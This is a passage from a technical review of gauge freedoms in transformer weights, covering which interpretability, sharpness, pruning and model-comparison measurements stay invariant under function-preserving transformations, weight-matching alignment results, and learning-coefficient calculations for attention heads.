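If the result changes in step 4 by more than rounding error, the measurement is not invariant. An unchanged result is weaker evidence, because it applies only to the kinds of transformation tested. For example, a test that uses only rotations would wrongly pass any measurement based on lengths and angles inside a head.

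### The framework of Yao, Li and Liu

Yao and colleagues require four things from any claim about a network's internal representations:

- a group G of changes that count as new descriptions of the same representation;
- an object space M, meaning the kind of object the claim is about and the rule by which G changes it;
- a procedure F that computes the object from the representation;
- a claim P about the object.

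One example is the statement that two tokens have similar keys in some head. The object is a pair of directions in key space, the procedure is to run the model and record the keys, and the claim might be that the cosine similarity of the two keys exceeds 0.9.

The framework has two conditions. The first is that F must be equivariant and P invariant under G. If φ is the representation, g a member of G and m an object in M, this means

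F(g·φ) = g·F(φ) and P(g·m) = P(m)

The second condition is that G must include every change that function-preserving weight transformations can produce where the measurement is taken. Without this condition, an analyst could satisfy the first one by choosing a small enough group. For example, the claim about keys is invariant if G contains only rotations. But the architecture also allows A to stretch key space, so G must include stretching, and the claim is not invariant under stretching.

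Meeting both conditions with a larger group makes a claim stronger. Yao and colleagues therefore sort common measurements by the largest group that preserves them:

| Largest group | Examples |
|---|---|
| All invertible linear maps, with shifts | rank, span, canonical correlations |
| Rotations and one common scale, with shifts | cosines between directions, angles between subspaces, leading principal components |
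| Rotations, with shifts | lengths, distances, reconstruction error |

In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, the only gauge freedoms are rotations and, if ε is negligible, a common scale. Cosines are therefore invariant, and so are lengths once the scale is fixed. Inside a head without RoPE, only the measurements in the top row are invariant.

If an analysis has several stages, the invariance test should cover all of them together. Canonical correlation analysis, for instance, gives the same result after any invertible linear map. SVCCA, a method for comparing networks, loses this property because it discards directions with small singular values before applying canonical correlation analysis, and a linear map can change which directions those are.

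### Directions that change activations and directions that read them

Researchers use vectors in the stream in two ways. A steering vector v is added to an activation h to change the model's behaviour. A linear probe w reads a property from the activation through the product hw, where w is a column. Both are lists of d numbers, but they change differently when h becomes hG:

v → vG, w → G⁻¹w

When a transformation G is applied to the activations, the steering vector v must change in the same way, and the probe w must change by the inverse of G to keep its reading the same. Suppose v and w both have the entries (1, 1), so their cosine is 1, and let G double the first coordinate. Then v becomes (2, 1), w becomes (½, 1), and their cosine falls to 0.8. Adding v still raises the probe's reading by 2, because the dot product vw is invariant.

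Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning probes into steering vectors that is compatible with every invertible G is the one that turns every probe into zero. If G is a rotation, however, G⁻¹ = G^T, so a transposed probe changes the same way a steering vector does. The cosine between a probe and a steering vector is therefore legitimate in the residual stream, but not in a head's query or key space.

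Adding a probe's coefficients to the stream is riskier than comparing directions, because the result depends on the stream's scale. If the stream doubles, a steering vector must double to have the same effect, but the probe's coefficients halve. One remedy is to normalise the probe and multiply it by the standard deviation of the activations along its direction. Yao and colleagues note that the Inference-Time Intervention method does this, and that the resulting vector scales correctly with the stream.

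### Common measurements

The table shows the results of the test for measurements of trained transformers. The results hold if the normalisation gains are folded in and, for query-key quantities, if the model has no RoPE.

| Measurement | Invariant? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Norm or singular values of W_Q | no | A can stretch W_Q if W_K shrinks to match |
| Cosine between two keys in a head | no | A changes angles in key space |
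| Size of a single weight, as used in magnitude pruning | no | A, B, Q and neuron scales all change single entries |
| Gradient norm of one matrix | no | scaling a matrix up scales its gradient down |
| Largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian | no | rescaling changes curvature |
| Singular values of W_K^T W_K′ for two heads | no | each head has its own A |
| Singular values of a QK or OV matrix | yes | A and B cancel, and Q preserves singular values |
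| Angles between the stream subspaces that two heads use | yes | A and B mix a subspace's spanning vectors but not the subspace itself |
| Composition score between two heads | yes | the head indices cancel, and Q preserves the Frobenius norm |
| Change in loss after removing a head | yes | removal sets the OV matrix to zero, whatever its factors |

RoPE does not rescue any of the measurements that fail.

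The earlier worked example, which changed W_Q from [1 0; 0 1] to [3 5; 1 2], shows the first failure. The singular values of W_Q go from 1 and 1 to 6.24 and 0.16, while those of the QK matrix stay at 2 and 1.

Magnitude pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, also gives different results for the two versions of the head. Pruning the smaller half of the entries in the original W_Q has no effect, because they are already zero. Pruning the smaller half in the second version leaves [3 5; 0 0] and changes the QK matrix from [2 0; 0 1] to [2 0; 0 0].

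Two similar calculations can also differ in whether their results are invariant. Yao and colleagues discuss work by Fokoué that uses the singular values of W_K^T W_K′ to measure the angles between two heads' subspaces. Those values depend on each head's choice of A. Replacing each matrix with an orthonormal basis for its columns, which a QR decomposition provides, removes this dependence, and the singular values are then the cosines of the angles. Yao and colleagues approve of the projection-kernel comparison by Yamagiwa and colleagues because it compares subspaces of the stream rather than coordinates inside the heads.

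Raw attention scores are also not invariant in a model with key biases and no RoPE, because changing the redundant key bias shifts them. *Architecture Before the Formula* counts one such free shift for each token and head.

### Cosines between keys

The next example works with or without RoPE. A head of width 4 has two rotary planes, coordinates 1–2 and coordinates 3–4. The transformation divides the first plane of every key by 3 and multiplies the second by 3, and does the opposite to every query.

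| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Query q | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (3, 0, 1, 0) |
| Key k₁ | (3, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 3, 0) |
| Key k₂ | (3, 0, −1, 0) | (1, 0, −3, 0) |
| q · k₁ | 6 | 6 |
| q · k₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine between k₁ and k₂ | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The transformation commutes with the rotations, so the scores at every position and the logits stay the same. But the two keys go from pointing in similar directions to pointing in nearly opposite ones.

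*KeyDiff* (Park, Jones and colleagues, 2025) uses such cosines to save memory. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with the length of the text. When the cache is full, KeyDiff discards the tokens whose keys are most similar to the others. It doesn't need attention weights, so it can process a long prompt in blocks without first computing which tokens later blocks will attend to.

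With this method, two Llama models lost at most 0.04% of their accuracy on LongBench, a set of tasks with long inputs, when the cache held about 8,000 tokens, and 1.5% when it held about 6,000. Park and colleagues explain this by the geometry of the keys. They observed that keys with low cosine similarity to the rest tend to receive high attention whatever the query, and derived bounds relating attention weights to the cosines between keys and queries.

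Yao and colleagues object that the cosines, key lengths and principal components used to explain the performance are not invariants of the computation, though they do not dispute the performance itself. RoPE doesn't solve the problem, because each rotary plane can still have its own scale. In these models, the sign of the cosine between a query and a key is invariant because it is the sign of their score, but the cosine's size is not.

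A gauge transformation can also change which tokens KeyDiff keeps. Suppose the example has a third key, (0, 3, 0, 0), and the cache can hold only two keys. The third key is perpendicular to k₁ and k₂ both before and after the transformation. Before it, k₁ and k₂ are similar, so KeyDiff discards one of them. Afterwards, they point in nearly opposite directions, so KeyDiff keeps both and discards the third key. The model's function is the same in both cases until KeyDiff removes a token.

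The observation about distinctive keys may well be true of the released weights, which have one definite geometry. But the function those weights compute cannot explain it alone. A full explanation would have to include why training produces weights in which distinctive keys attract attention.

Yao and colleagues also derive an invariant replacement for the cosine. Let Ω be the average of q^T q over the queries that the model actually produces, and define the distance between two keys by

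d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂) Ω (k₁ − k₂)^T

This distance is the mean squared change in the score, before division by √d_h, when one key replaces the other. For the single query in the table, it is 36 before and after the transformation. If the queries are spread equally in all directions and the keys have equal lengths, the distance ranks pairs of keys as the cosine does. Yao and colleagues do not test whether a cache based on this distance would perform better.

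### Sharpness of the loss

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns flat minima. Many researchers have proposed that a network generalises better at a flat minimum, where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. A common measure of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that sharpness, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, can be made arbitrarily large without changing the network's function. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, multiplying the first weight matrix by a positive α and dividing the second by α leaves the function unchanged. This rescaling divides the first matrix's diagonal block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the second's by α². At any minimum where the Hessian is not zero, a small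 enough or large enough α therefore makes the largest eigenvalue as large as desired.

The two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 6)² illustrates this numerically. At any minimum, the largest Hessian eigenvalue is a² + b². The table also gives the largest increase in loss, to second order, for a small step of size ρ. In the middle column, step size is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(δa² + δb²). In the last column, it is √((δa/a)² + (δb/b)²), which measures each change relative to its weight.

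| Weights (a, b) | Largest eigenvalue | Worst increase, ordinary step | Worst increase, relative step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (√6, √6) | 12 | 6ρ² | 36ρ² |
| (2, 3) | 13 | 6.5ρ² | 36ρ² |
| (0.002, 3000) | 9,000,000 | 4,500,000ρ² | 36ρ² |

Another definition of flatness uses the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays low. Dinh and colleagues proved that this volume is infinite for every minimum of their ReLU network where the weight matrices are nonzero, so it cannot distinguish between those minima. In the two-weight network, the region is a strip that extends infinitely along the hyperbola.

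These results show that raw sharpness is not a property of the function, but it could still predict generalisation among networks trained in the usual way. More recent evidence is mixed. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that both sharp and flat models can generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks.

Adaptive sharpness measures each change relative to the size of the weight, as in the last column of the table. This handles the rescaling of single weights but not a general matrix A, and da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, suggest that this is why earlier work found little correlation between sharpness and generalisation in transformers. They define a sharpness on the quotient space, which has one point for each orbit. For a change X to W_Q, one of their two measures of squared step size is

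tr((W_Q^T W_Q)⁻¹ X^T X)

plus the same expression for W_K. When W_Q becomes W_Q A, X becomes XA, and the factors of A cancel in the trace. Their method also ignores steps along the orbit and follows curved paths suited to this measure of length instead of straight lines.

Da Silva and colleagues first tested 50 small linear networks, in which each weight is a product of two numbers. The rank correlation between sharpness and test error was −0.68 for adaptive sharpness and −0.83 and −0.86 for their two corrected versions. Sharper networks therefore tended to have lower error, the opposite of what the flat-minimum hypothesis predicts, so a corrected measure can predict error better without supporting that hypothesis. They also report strong correlations for transformers that classify images and text.

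Invariance also doesn't determine a unique measure of sharpness, since both of their versions are invariant but give different values. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) instead measures a weight change by how much it alters the outputs on the training data. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) proves links between flatness on a quotient space and generalisation.

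### Gradients as a measure of importance

A gradient measures how quickly the loss changes with each weight, so researchers often treat a large gradient as a sign that the weight is important. But scaling a matrix by c scales its gradient by 1/c. In the two-weight network with input 1 and an output error of e, the gradient is (be, ae), so the first weight has the larger gradient at (2, 3) and the second has the larger gradient at (6, 1).

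Kim's gradient study, which includes the ELECTRA pruning experiment, turns this into a general audit. It rescales a trained model's weights, confirms that its predictions are unchanged, and then compares the gradient scores, and the decisions based on them, before and after the rescaling. Comparing decisions matters because a score can change without affecting which heads a pruning method removes.

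Kim's proof that rescaling can produce any ranking of SwiGLU neurons also covers attention heads. Suppose a head's score is the sum of the squared gradient norms of its two matrices, p and r. Dividing the first matrix by c and multiplying the second by c changes the score to pc² + r/c². This has a minimum but no maximum, so one can raise the heads' scores one by one until they are in the desired order.

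In 66 tests on layers of text classifiers, the lists of the three most important heads before and after rescaling typically shared only one head. One form of private training shrinks any example's gradient that is larger than a set threshold, and rescaling also changed which side of that threshold the gradient fell on for a median of 20.8% of examples.

With scale factors between 0.5 and 2, pruning 15% of a RoBERTa model's heads gave accuracies that differed by 17.89 percentage points on one task and by less than one point on another, although the choice of heads changed in both. The public models Kim examined were already close to balanced, needing factors of only 0.837 to 1.077. The experiments show that gradient rankings are not properties of the function, but the error is probably smaller in an ordinary model that nobody has rescaled.

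Three alternatives gave the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 tests: removing each head and measuring the effect, multiplying each weight norm by its gradient norm, and balancing the matrices before computing gradients. Multiplying the norms cancels a scale factor but not a general A. For the general case, Kim derives a score from the gradient with respect to the matrix product, which is the same for every choice of factors. An invariant score can still be a poor guide to pruning, and Kim warns that balancing can lead to removing the wrong heads.

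In a checklist for new measurements, Kim states that RoPE reduces the query-key freedom to a common scale for each head. Yao and colleagues instead derive a separate scale and rotation for each plane, which agrees with the calculation for rotary heads above. The cosine between k₁ and k₂ would pass a test based on Kim's checklist because a common scale leaves it at 0.8, but separate scales for the two planes change it to −0.8.

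## Comparing two trained networks once the freedoms are removed

Two networks trained from different random starting weights usually end up with very different weights, even when they perform equally well. Part of this difference comes from gauge freedoms. To find out how much, researchers apply gauge transformations and reorderings to one network until it matches the other as closely as possible, then measure the difference that remains.

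### The loss barrier

The usual test blends the two networks' weights. Let θ and θ′ be the two sets of weights and L the loss. For each t between 0 and 1, the blend tθ + (1 − t)θ′ is a network with the same architecture. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which its loss exceeds the same blend of the two original losses:

B = max over t of [L(tθ + (1 − t)θ′) − tL(θ) − (1 − t)L(θ′)]

Two networks are linearly mode connected if B is close to zero.

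Gauge differences alone can produce a large barrier. In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 6)², the settings (1, 6) and (6, 1) both compute 6x. Their average, (3.5, 3.5), computes 12.25x and has a loss of 19.5. Applying c = 6 to the first setting turns it into the second, and the barrier disappears. Similarly, averaging the two equivalent versions of the attention head from the earlier worked example gives the QK matrix [3.5 0; 0 1.75] instead of [2 0; 0 1], so every score is 1.75 times its correct value.

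Applying the same gauge transformation to both networks doesn't change the barrier, because the transformation acts linearly on the weights and so transforms every blend identically. The barrier therefore depends only on how one network is aligned relative to the other. The lowest barrier over all alignments is an invariant of the pair, and the barrier measured at any one alignment is an upper limit on it.

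### Aligning one network to the other

Weight matching aligns two networks by comparing their weights, without running either network on data. The steps below combine the procedures of Theus and colleagues, Tran and colleagues, and Li and Shen. Primes mark the network being transformed to match the other, and both networks have their gains folded in.

1. Rotate the stream. Stack all the writing matrices and the transposed reading matrices into one tall matrix R with d columns. The rotation Q that minimises |R − R′Q|² comes from the SVD R′^T R = U S V^T, as Q = UV^T.
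2. Match the heads. For each pair of heads in a layer, add the squared distance between their QK matrices to the squared distance between their OV matrices. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then finds the pairing with the lowest total.
3. Fit the matrices inside each head. Choose A to minimise |W_Q − W_Q′A|² + |W_K − W_K′A^−T|², and choose B in the same way for the values and outputs. Tran and colleagues start from the best rotation, which an SVD provides, and improve it by gradient descent.
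4. Match the neurons. Solve another assignment problem, which pairs neurons with similar input and output vectors.
5. Repeat, because each step depends on the others. In small vision transformers, Theus and colleagues found that the barrier stopped falling after about five rounds.

The rotation comes first because it changes the entries of every QK and OV matrix. The distances in step 2 don't depend on A or B, so arbitrary choices inside the heads cannot affect the pairing.

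With RoPE, step 3 fits one complex number c per plane by minimising |u − cu′|² + |v − v′/c̄|², where u and v are the plane's complex query and key vectors. An exact formula gives the best phase for any given magnitude of c, so the search is only over the magnitude.

Tran and colleagues use W_Q W_K^T in step 2 even for RoPE models, although only the matrices C_k capture the whole invariant. This shortcut seems to have done little harm in their tests. With four heads, the chosen order ranked between second and fifth best of the 24 possible orders on average, both with and without RoPE.

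Learned matching starts from this result and then trains the alignment. Each step blends the two networks, computes the blend's loss on real data, and adjusts the transformations by gradient descent to reduce that loss. The original weights stay fixed, so each network still computes its own function.

### From small networks to large ones

Theus and colleagues trained six-layer vision transformers (ViTs) on CIFAR-10 from four random seeds, and two six-layer GPT-2-style models on books. Li and Shen used pairs of published models, including ViT-Large and the language model Pythia 1B. The table shows the loss barriers.

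| Alignment | Small ViT | Small GPT-2 | ViT-Large | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 | 6.47 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 1.57 | 6.48 | 4.75 |
| Learned matching | 0.00 | 0.41 | 1.23 | 0.42 |
| Learned on both networks, with A and B | not tested | not tested | 0.66 | 0.23 |

Weight matching removes most of the barrier between the small models but none of it between the large ones. Learned matching lowers the barrier for both sizes, although it eliminates it only for the small ViTs.

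The results for small models require the stream rotation. When Theus and colleagues allowed only reorderings of the stream's coordinates, learned matching left a barrier of 0.45 for the ViTs and 1.58 for GPT-2. With rotations allowed, training kept almost the same pairing of heads and neurons that weight matching had found, and mainly made small corrections to the rotation. Training that started from the weight-matching solution reached zero barrier in one or two passes through the data, but from an unaligned start a barrier remained after 15 passes.

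Tran and colleagues isolated the freedom inside the heads by re-initialising the first attention layer of a trained model and retraining only that layer from different seeds. The frozen layers kept the stream's coordinates fixed, so the stream needed no rotation. In six-layer image and text classifiers, reordering the heads left 62–91% of the unaligned loss barrier. Adding a rotation inside each head reduced this to 10–16%, and the full fit reduced it to 7–12%. Most of the barrier therefore came from the continuous freedoms rather than the order of the heads. The experiment covered only one layer, and both versions of that layer had to work with the same frozen network, which probably made them more alike than layers of two independent networks.

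Tran and colleagues found linear connectivity only on small datasets when they retrained all the attention and MLP layers. On ImageNet, the average of two aligned ViTs classified 29.7% of images correctly, compared with 85.2% for the originals. GPT-2 models trained on large text collections were not linearly connected either. The researchers suggest that larger datasets and models make the loss landscape too complex for linear connectivity.

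Li and Shen's weight matching also failed on large models, which is consistent with this failure. Tran and colleagues compared weights without rotating the stream, while Li and Shen rotated it and trained the alignment on the loss. Model size is unlikely to be the obstacle. Tran and colleagues' language models were small, with a stream only 192 wide for one of the datasets, and among Li and Shen's Pythia models, the barrier after alignment fell as the models got larger, from 0.37 at 410 million parameters to 0.18 at 6.9 billion.

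### How connected the large models are

The barrier of 0.18 between the two 6.9-billion-parameter models understates how much the loss rises along the path between them. The models' perplexities on WikiText are 13.2 and 13.0, and the midpoint's is 15.7. But a blend of nine parts of one model to one part of the other has a perplexity of about 9.7, lower than either original. The loss rises by 0.48 from that blend to the midpoint.

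This dip probably occurs because Li and Shen also trained the alignment on WikiText. For a model of this size, the stream rotation and the value-output matrices alone have about 25 million free dimensions. Changing the alignment changes the blends, so training can adapt them to the dataset. The same nine-to-one blend has a perplexity of 16.2 without alignment, so the improvement comes from the alignment.

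On other tasks, the blends perform much worse than the originals. The midpoint of the two Pythia 1B models scored 64.4% on SciQ, a set of science questions, compared with 83.9% for an original model. On ARC-Easy, another science test, it scored 37.2% compared with 56.7%. For ViT-Large, accuracy was 85.8% and 83.0% at the two ends of the path and fell to 69.4% at the worst point between them.

The models in these pairs differ in training data as well as seed. In each Pythia pair, one model learned from the Pile, a text collection, and the other from a deduplicated version. One ViT in each pair had extra training on a larger image dataset. This makes the comparison harder than one between models that differ only in seed, and some of the remaining barrier may reflect the data. Two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models kept a barrier of 1.53 after alignment, which Li and Shen suggest may be due to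 differences in training data, initialisation or optimisation.

### What a remaining barrier can mean

A barrier that remains after alignment may reflect a real difference between the networks or a poor search for the best alignment. Li and Shen compared learning transformations for one network with learning them for both, and proved that the two versions can reach exactly the same alignments. Learning both still lowered the barrier from 0.27 to 0.18 for Pythia 160M and from 1.05 to 0.82 for ViT-Base, so this reduction came from better search alone.

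Tran and colleagues argue that failure cannot rule out connectivity, because nobody has a complete list of the symmetries of a deep transformer and there is generally no way to certify that an alignment is the best one. One useful control is to apply a random gauge transformation and reordering to a copy of a network, then check whether the method can align it with the original. A method that fails this test is too weak to support any conclusion, but passing is only modest evidence that the method is adequate, because an exact copy is much easier to match than an independently trained network.

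A barrier that remains even after the best possible alignment would not imply that the two networks use different mechanisms, because the test only covers straight lines between them. A curved path of low loss may still join them, as the hyperbola joins (1, 6) and (6, 1).

A barrier near zero is more informative, but it concerns average loss, so the two networks can still disagree on individual inputs. Matched heads may also do different jobs. Checking whether they do requires comparing their invariants, or removing each head and comparing the effects.

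### Transferring a skill between models

Alignment also matters when researchers copy a skill by adding weights. Task arithmetic subtracts a model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version, then adds the difference to another model. The difference is only meaningful in the coordinates where it was computed. Suppose fine-tuning changes the two-weight network from (2, 3) to (2, 4), so that it computes 8x instead of 6x. Adding the difference, (0, 1), to the equivalent network (6, 1) gives (6, 2), which computes 12x. Converting (6, 1) to (2, 3) before adding the difference gives the intended 8x.

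Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, tested whether aligning weights helps transfer reasoning skill between models, using three descended from Llama 3.1 8B. They subtracted the weights of Llama-3.1-Instruct from those of Nemotron-Nano, a version of it with further training in reasoning, and added the difference to Tulu 3, a separately fine-tuned model. On six sets of reasoning problems, Tulu 3's mean score rose from 20.7% to 62.8% without alignment, and to 64.0% when its weights were first aligned to those of Llama-3.1-Instruct. These means are calculated from the six scores listed in the paper, and they differ from the averages it reports for the two merged models (63.3% and 64.4%).

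The extra gain was small and came almost entirely from two sets of competition problems, while the score on a third set fell. The models also needed little alignment because they share an ancestor, and the best reordering of their neurons left them all in place.

The method also fits a general rotation to the queries and keys, which RoPE does not allow, so the aligned Tulu 3 is not exactly equivalent to the original. When Horoi and colleagues chose the alignment by comparing activations instead of weights, the merged model scored 12.5% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, compared with 29.2% without alignment. The experiment shows that alignment can help a little between related models, but it doesn't test transfer between independently trained ones.

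### Recognising a copied model

Anyone who copies a model can use gauge freedom to disguise it. Rotating the stream, inserting random matrices A and B into the heads and reordering the neurons would change almost every weight without changing any prediction. Comparing the weights directly would show no resemblance, but the invariants would still match.

The singular values of the OV matrices are a convenient fingerprint. After folding the gains, an investigator can compute these values for every head, divide them all by their overall size to remove the free scale of the stream, and compare the two models layer by layer, allowing the heads within each layer to be in any order. A model with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B has 131,072 of these values. With RoPE, the sizes of the matrices C_k give a similar set for the queries and keys.

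Some agreement between invariants is expected even without copying. Every two-weight network that learns to compute 6x has the product ab = 6, so a matching product is no evidence that one network was derived from another. An investigator therefore needs to know how closely the invariants of independently trained models agree. Agreement to several digits across thousands of singular values would be hard to explain without a common origin. A mismatch is weaker evidence of independence, because training a copy further changes its function and therefore its invariants.

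## Loss-landscape degeneracy and the learning coefficient

A gauge transformation preserves a network's output on every input, so it preserves the loss on every dataset. Suppose a network is at a minimum of the loss L, and let θ(t) be a path along its orbit that starts there in the direction v. Every point on the path is also a minimum, so ∇L(θ(t)) = 0 for all t. Differentiating at t = 0 gives

Hv = 0

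where H is the Hessian. Each independent direction of a gauge freedom therefore gives the Hessian a zero eigenvalue at a minimum. In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 6)², the Hessian at (2, 3) is [9 6; 6 4], and multiplying it by the orbit's direction, (2, −3), gives zero. For a head's queries and keys, the flat directions are (W_Q X, −W_K X^T), where X is any d_h by d_h matrix.

This argument works only at a minimum. At (1, 1), the Hessian of the same loss is [1 −4; −4 1], with eigenvalues 5 and −3, although the loss is constant along the orbit through that point. The orbit is curved, so a straight step along v leaves it, and the loss changes because the gradient is nonzero. The Fisher information matrix avoids this problem because it uses only first derivatives of the model's log-probabilities. Varadarajan and colleagues note that gauge directions lie in its kernel.

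A direction can have a zero Hessian eigenvalue without being free. For example, the loss w⁴ has a second derivative of zero at w = 0, but any change to w from there raises the loss. Counting zero eigenvalues can therefore overstate the number of free directions.

### Measuring degeneracy by volume

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, measures degeneracy by volume instead. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of it. As ε shrinks,

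V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) defines the coefficient for a small ball around one minimum, using the expected loss over the data distribution. When m = 1, halving a small ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying weights to that tolerance takes λ more bits. The coefficient also affects generalisation, since a Bayesian learner trained on n examples has an expected loss about λ/n above the minimum.

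The simplest case has N parameters, of which N_free directions have no effect, and a loss that is quadratic in the rest:

L = L_min + Σ h_i u_i²

The low-loss region is an ellipsoid in the N − N_free directions that matter, with half-axes √(ε/h_i). In the free directions its extent does not depend on ε. The volume is therefore proportional to ε^((N − N_free)/2), which gives

λ = (N − N_free)/2

A model with no free directions has λ = N/2, and each free direction lowers this by ½.

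In the two-weight network, λ is ½. The low-loss region is a strip along the hyperbola with half-width about √(2ε)/√(a² + b²). The half-width is 0.39√ε at (2, 3) and 0.0005√ε at (0.002, 3000), so the sharpness changes the constant c but not the exponent. Lau and colleagues prove this in general. Near a given point, a smooth, invertible change of variables multiplies volumes by factors between two positive constants, which cannot change the exponent. The coefficient is therefore invariant under gauge transformations, unlike the volume V(ε) or the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

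### One head with a full-rank product

Varadarajan and colleagues calculated the learning coefficient for the query and key matrices of one head without RoPE, in a graph transformer whose tokens are the nodes of a graph. They trained only W_Q and W_K, to reproduce the attention weights of a "teacher" head with a known QK matrix. They assumed that any change to the QK matrix changes some attention weights. Under this assumption, the loss near the teacher's solution lies between two constant multiples of the squared distance between the trained QK matrix and the teacher's.

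If the teacher's QK matrix has rank d_h, the only free directions are the d_h² gauge directions, and the loss is quadratic in the others. The pair has 2·d·d_h parameters, so

λ = (2·d·d_h − d_h²)/2

For d = 768 and d_h = 64, the coefficient is 47,104, compared with 49,152 if every parameter mattered.

The assumption fails for a head behind a LayerNorm, because LayerNorm removes the all-ones direction from the head's input. Replacing d with d − 1 corrects the count to 47,040. With RoPE, the pair has only d_h free directions, so the count for typical weights is 49,120 without the LayerNorm correction.

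### When the product has lower rank

The two-weight network shows what changes at lower rank. If the target is zero, the loss is ½(ab)² and the minima are the two axes. At the origin, the Hessian is zero, so half its rank is 0. The origin's orbit is a single point, so half the difference between the parameter count and the orbit's dimension is 1. The learning coefficient λ is ½, which differs from both. To derive it, note that the part of the square |a|, |b| ≤ 1 where |ab| ≤ δ has area 4δ(1 − log δ). The loss is at most ε when |ab| ≤ √(2ε), so setting δ = √(2ε) gives λ = ½ and m = 2.

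A head behaves similarly when its QK matrix has a rank r below d_h. In its balanced SVD factors, s = d_h − r columns of W_Q are zero, and so are the matching columns of W_K. The unused query columns are free while the key columns stay at zero, but changing both sets can alter the product. Varadarajan and colleagues prove that, in suitable coordinates, the loss near this point behaves like

|u|² + |YZ|²

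The vector u contains r(2d − r) ordinary quadratic directions. The (d − r) × s matrix Y and the s × (d − r) matrix Z together describe the unused columns. The term |YZ|² is fourth order, so it contributes nothing to the Hessian. The remaining r(2d_h − r) directions are flat and run along the orbit.

This orbit has fewer than d_h² dimensions because transformations that only mix the zero columns leave the weights unchanged. For r = 32 and d_h = 64, it has 3,072 dimensions. Other pairs with the same product lie on orbits of up to 4,096 dimensions, and some of these orbits come arbitrarily close to the balanced pair. Subtracting d_h² from the parameter count is therefore wrong here.

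We can find the coefficient by measuring the set where YZ = 0. If Y has rank j, it has j(d − r + s − j) degrees of freedom. Each column of Z must lie in the null space of Y, which gives Z another (s − j)(d − r). The number of dimensions lost, or codimension, is then

s(d − r) − j(s − j)

It is smallest when j is as close as possible to s/2. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, prove that the learning coefficient for a product of matrices is half the codimension of the solution set. (For other losses this is only an upper limit.) Adding the quadratic directions gives

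λ = ½[r(2d − r) + s(d − r) − ⌊s²/4⌋]

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If s is odd, two values of j tie and the multiplicity is 2.

Aoyagi and Watanabe had already solved the problem for a product of any two matrices in 2005. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, tabulate their formula, which has several cases. For M inputs, N outputs, inner width H and rank r, the case that applies to a head is

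λ = MN/2 − (M + N − H − r)²/8

plus ⅛ if M + N + H + r is odd. Setting M = N = d and H = d_h reproduces the result above. For d = 768, d_h = 64 and r = 32, it gives 294,912 − 259,200 = 35,712. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) recalculated the coefficient for particular sizes and ranks and obtained the same values as Aoyagi and Watanabe.

The next table compares the coefficient at the balanced pair with the two simpler counts, for d = 768 and d_h = 64.

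| Rank of the QK matrix | Half the Hessian's rank | Learning coefficient | Half of (parameters − orbit dimension) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 47,104 | 47,104 | 47,104 |
| 32 | 24,064 | 35,712 | 47,616 |
| 16 | 12,160 | 29,920 | 48,256 |
| 0 | 0 | 24,064 | 49,152 |

The coefficient is constant on each orbit, but it can differ between orbits whose weights compute the same function. Varadarajan and colleagues calculate it only for the balanced pair and its orbit. The same expression also covers the case where the key columns stay at zero but W_Q has full rank. Y then has rank s, and |YZ|² is quadratic in every entry of Z. For r = 32, this gives a coefficient of 35,840 instead of 35,712, although the QK matrix is the same.

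### Which reductions depend on what the network learned

Gauge freedom lowers the learning coefficient of every full-rank head of a given size by the same amount, d_h²/2, whatever the head has learned. Typical weight settings of one architecture also have the same number of free directions, so the reduction for the whole model is constant too. It therefore cannot explain why one trained network generalises better than another of the same architecture, or why a network's learning coefficient changes during training.

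The additional reduction at low rank does depend on training. In the example, learning a QK matrix of rank 32 instead of 64 lowers the coefficient by 11,392. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) describes a difficulty for statisticians who use the coefficient to choose a model's rank, since the coefficient itself depends on the rank they are trying to find.

Lau and colleagues found differences of this second kind in ResNet18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower estimated coefficients and higher test accuracy. All the networks had the same architecture, so the constant reduction cannot explain the differences. The true coefficients are unknown, so only the relative sizes of the estimates are informative.

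Permutations do not change the learning coefficient. Reordering a layer's neurons produces separate copies of a minimum, each surrounded by the same volume of low-loss weights. Counting all the copies multiplies V(ε) by a constant, which leaves the exponent unchanged. The possible orderings of the 3,072 neurons in a GPT-2 small layer save about 31,000 bits at every tolerance, whereas a continuous free direction saves another half bit each time ε is halved.

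### Behavioural loss and effective parameter count

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, identify three obstacles to using the coefficient to study a trained network:

- Two networks can have the same average loss while computing different functions, and the coefficient counts both as equally good.
- The definition requires a local minimum, but researchers often study networks that have not finished training.
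- The limit of small ε counts only exact freedom, whereas two networks that differ by a little noise may be equivalent for practical purposes.

For the first two problems, they replace the training loss with a behavioural loss, which measures how far a network's outputs are from those of the original network with weights θ*:

L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σ |f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)|²

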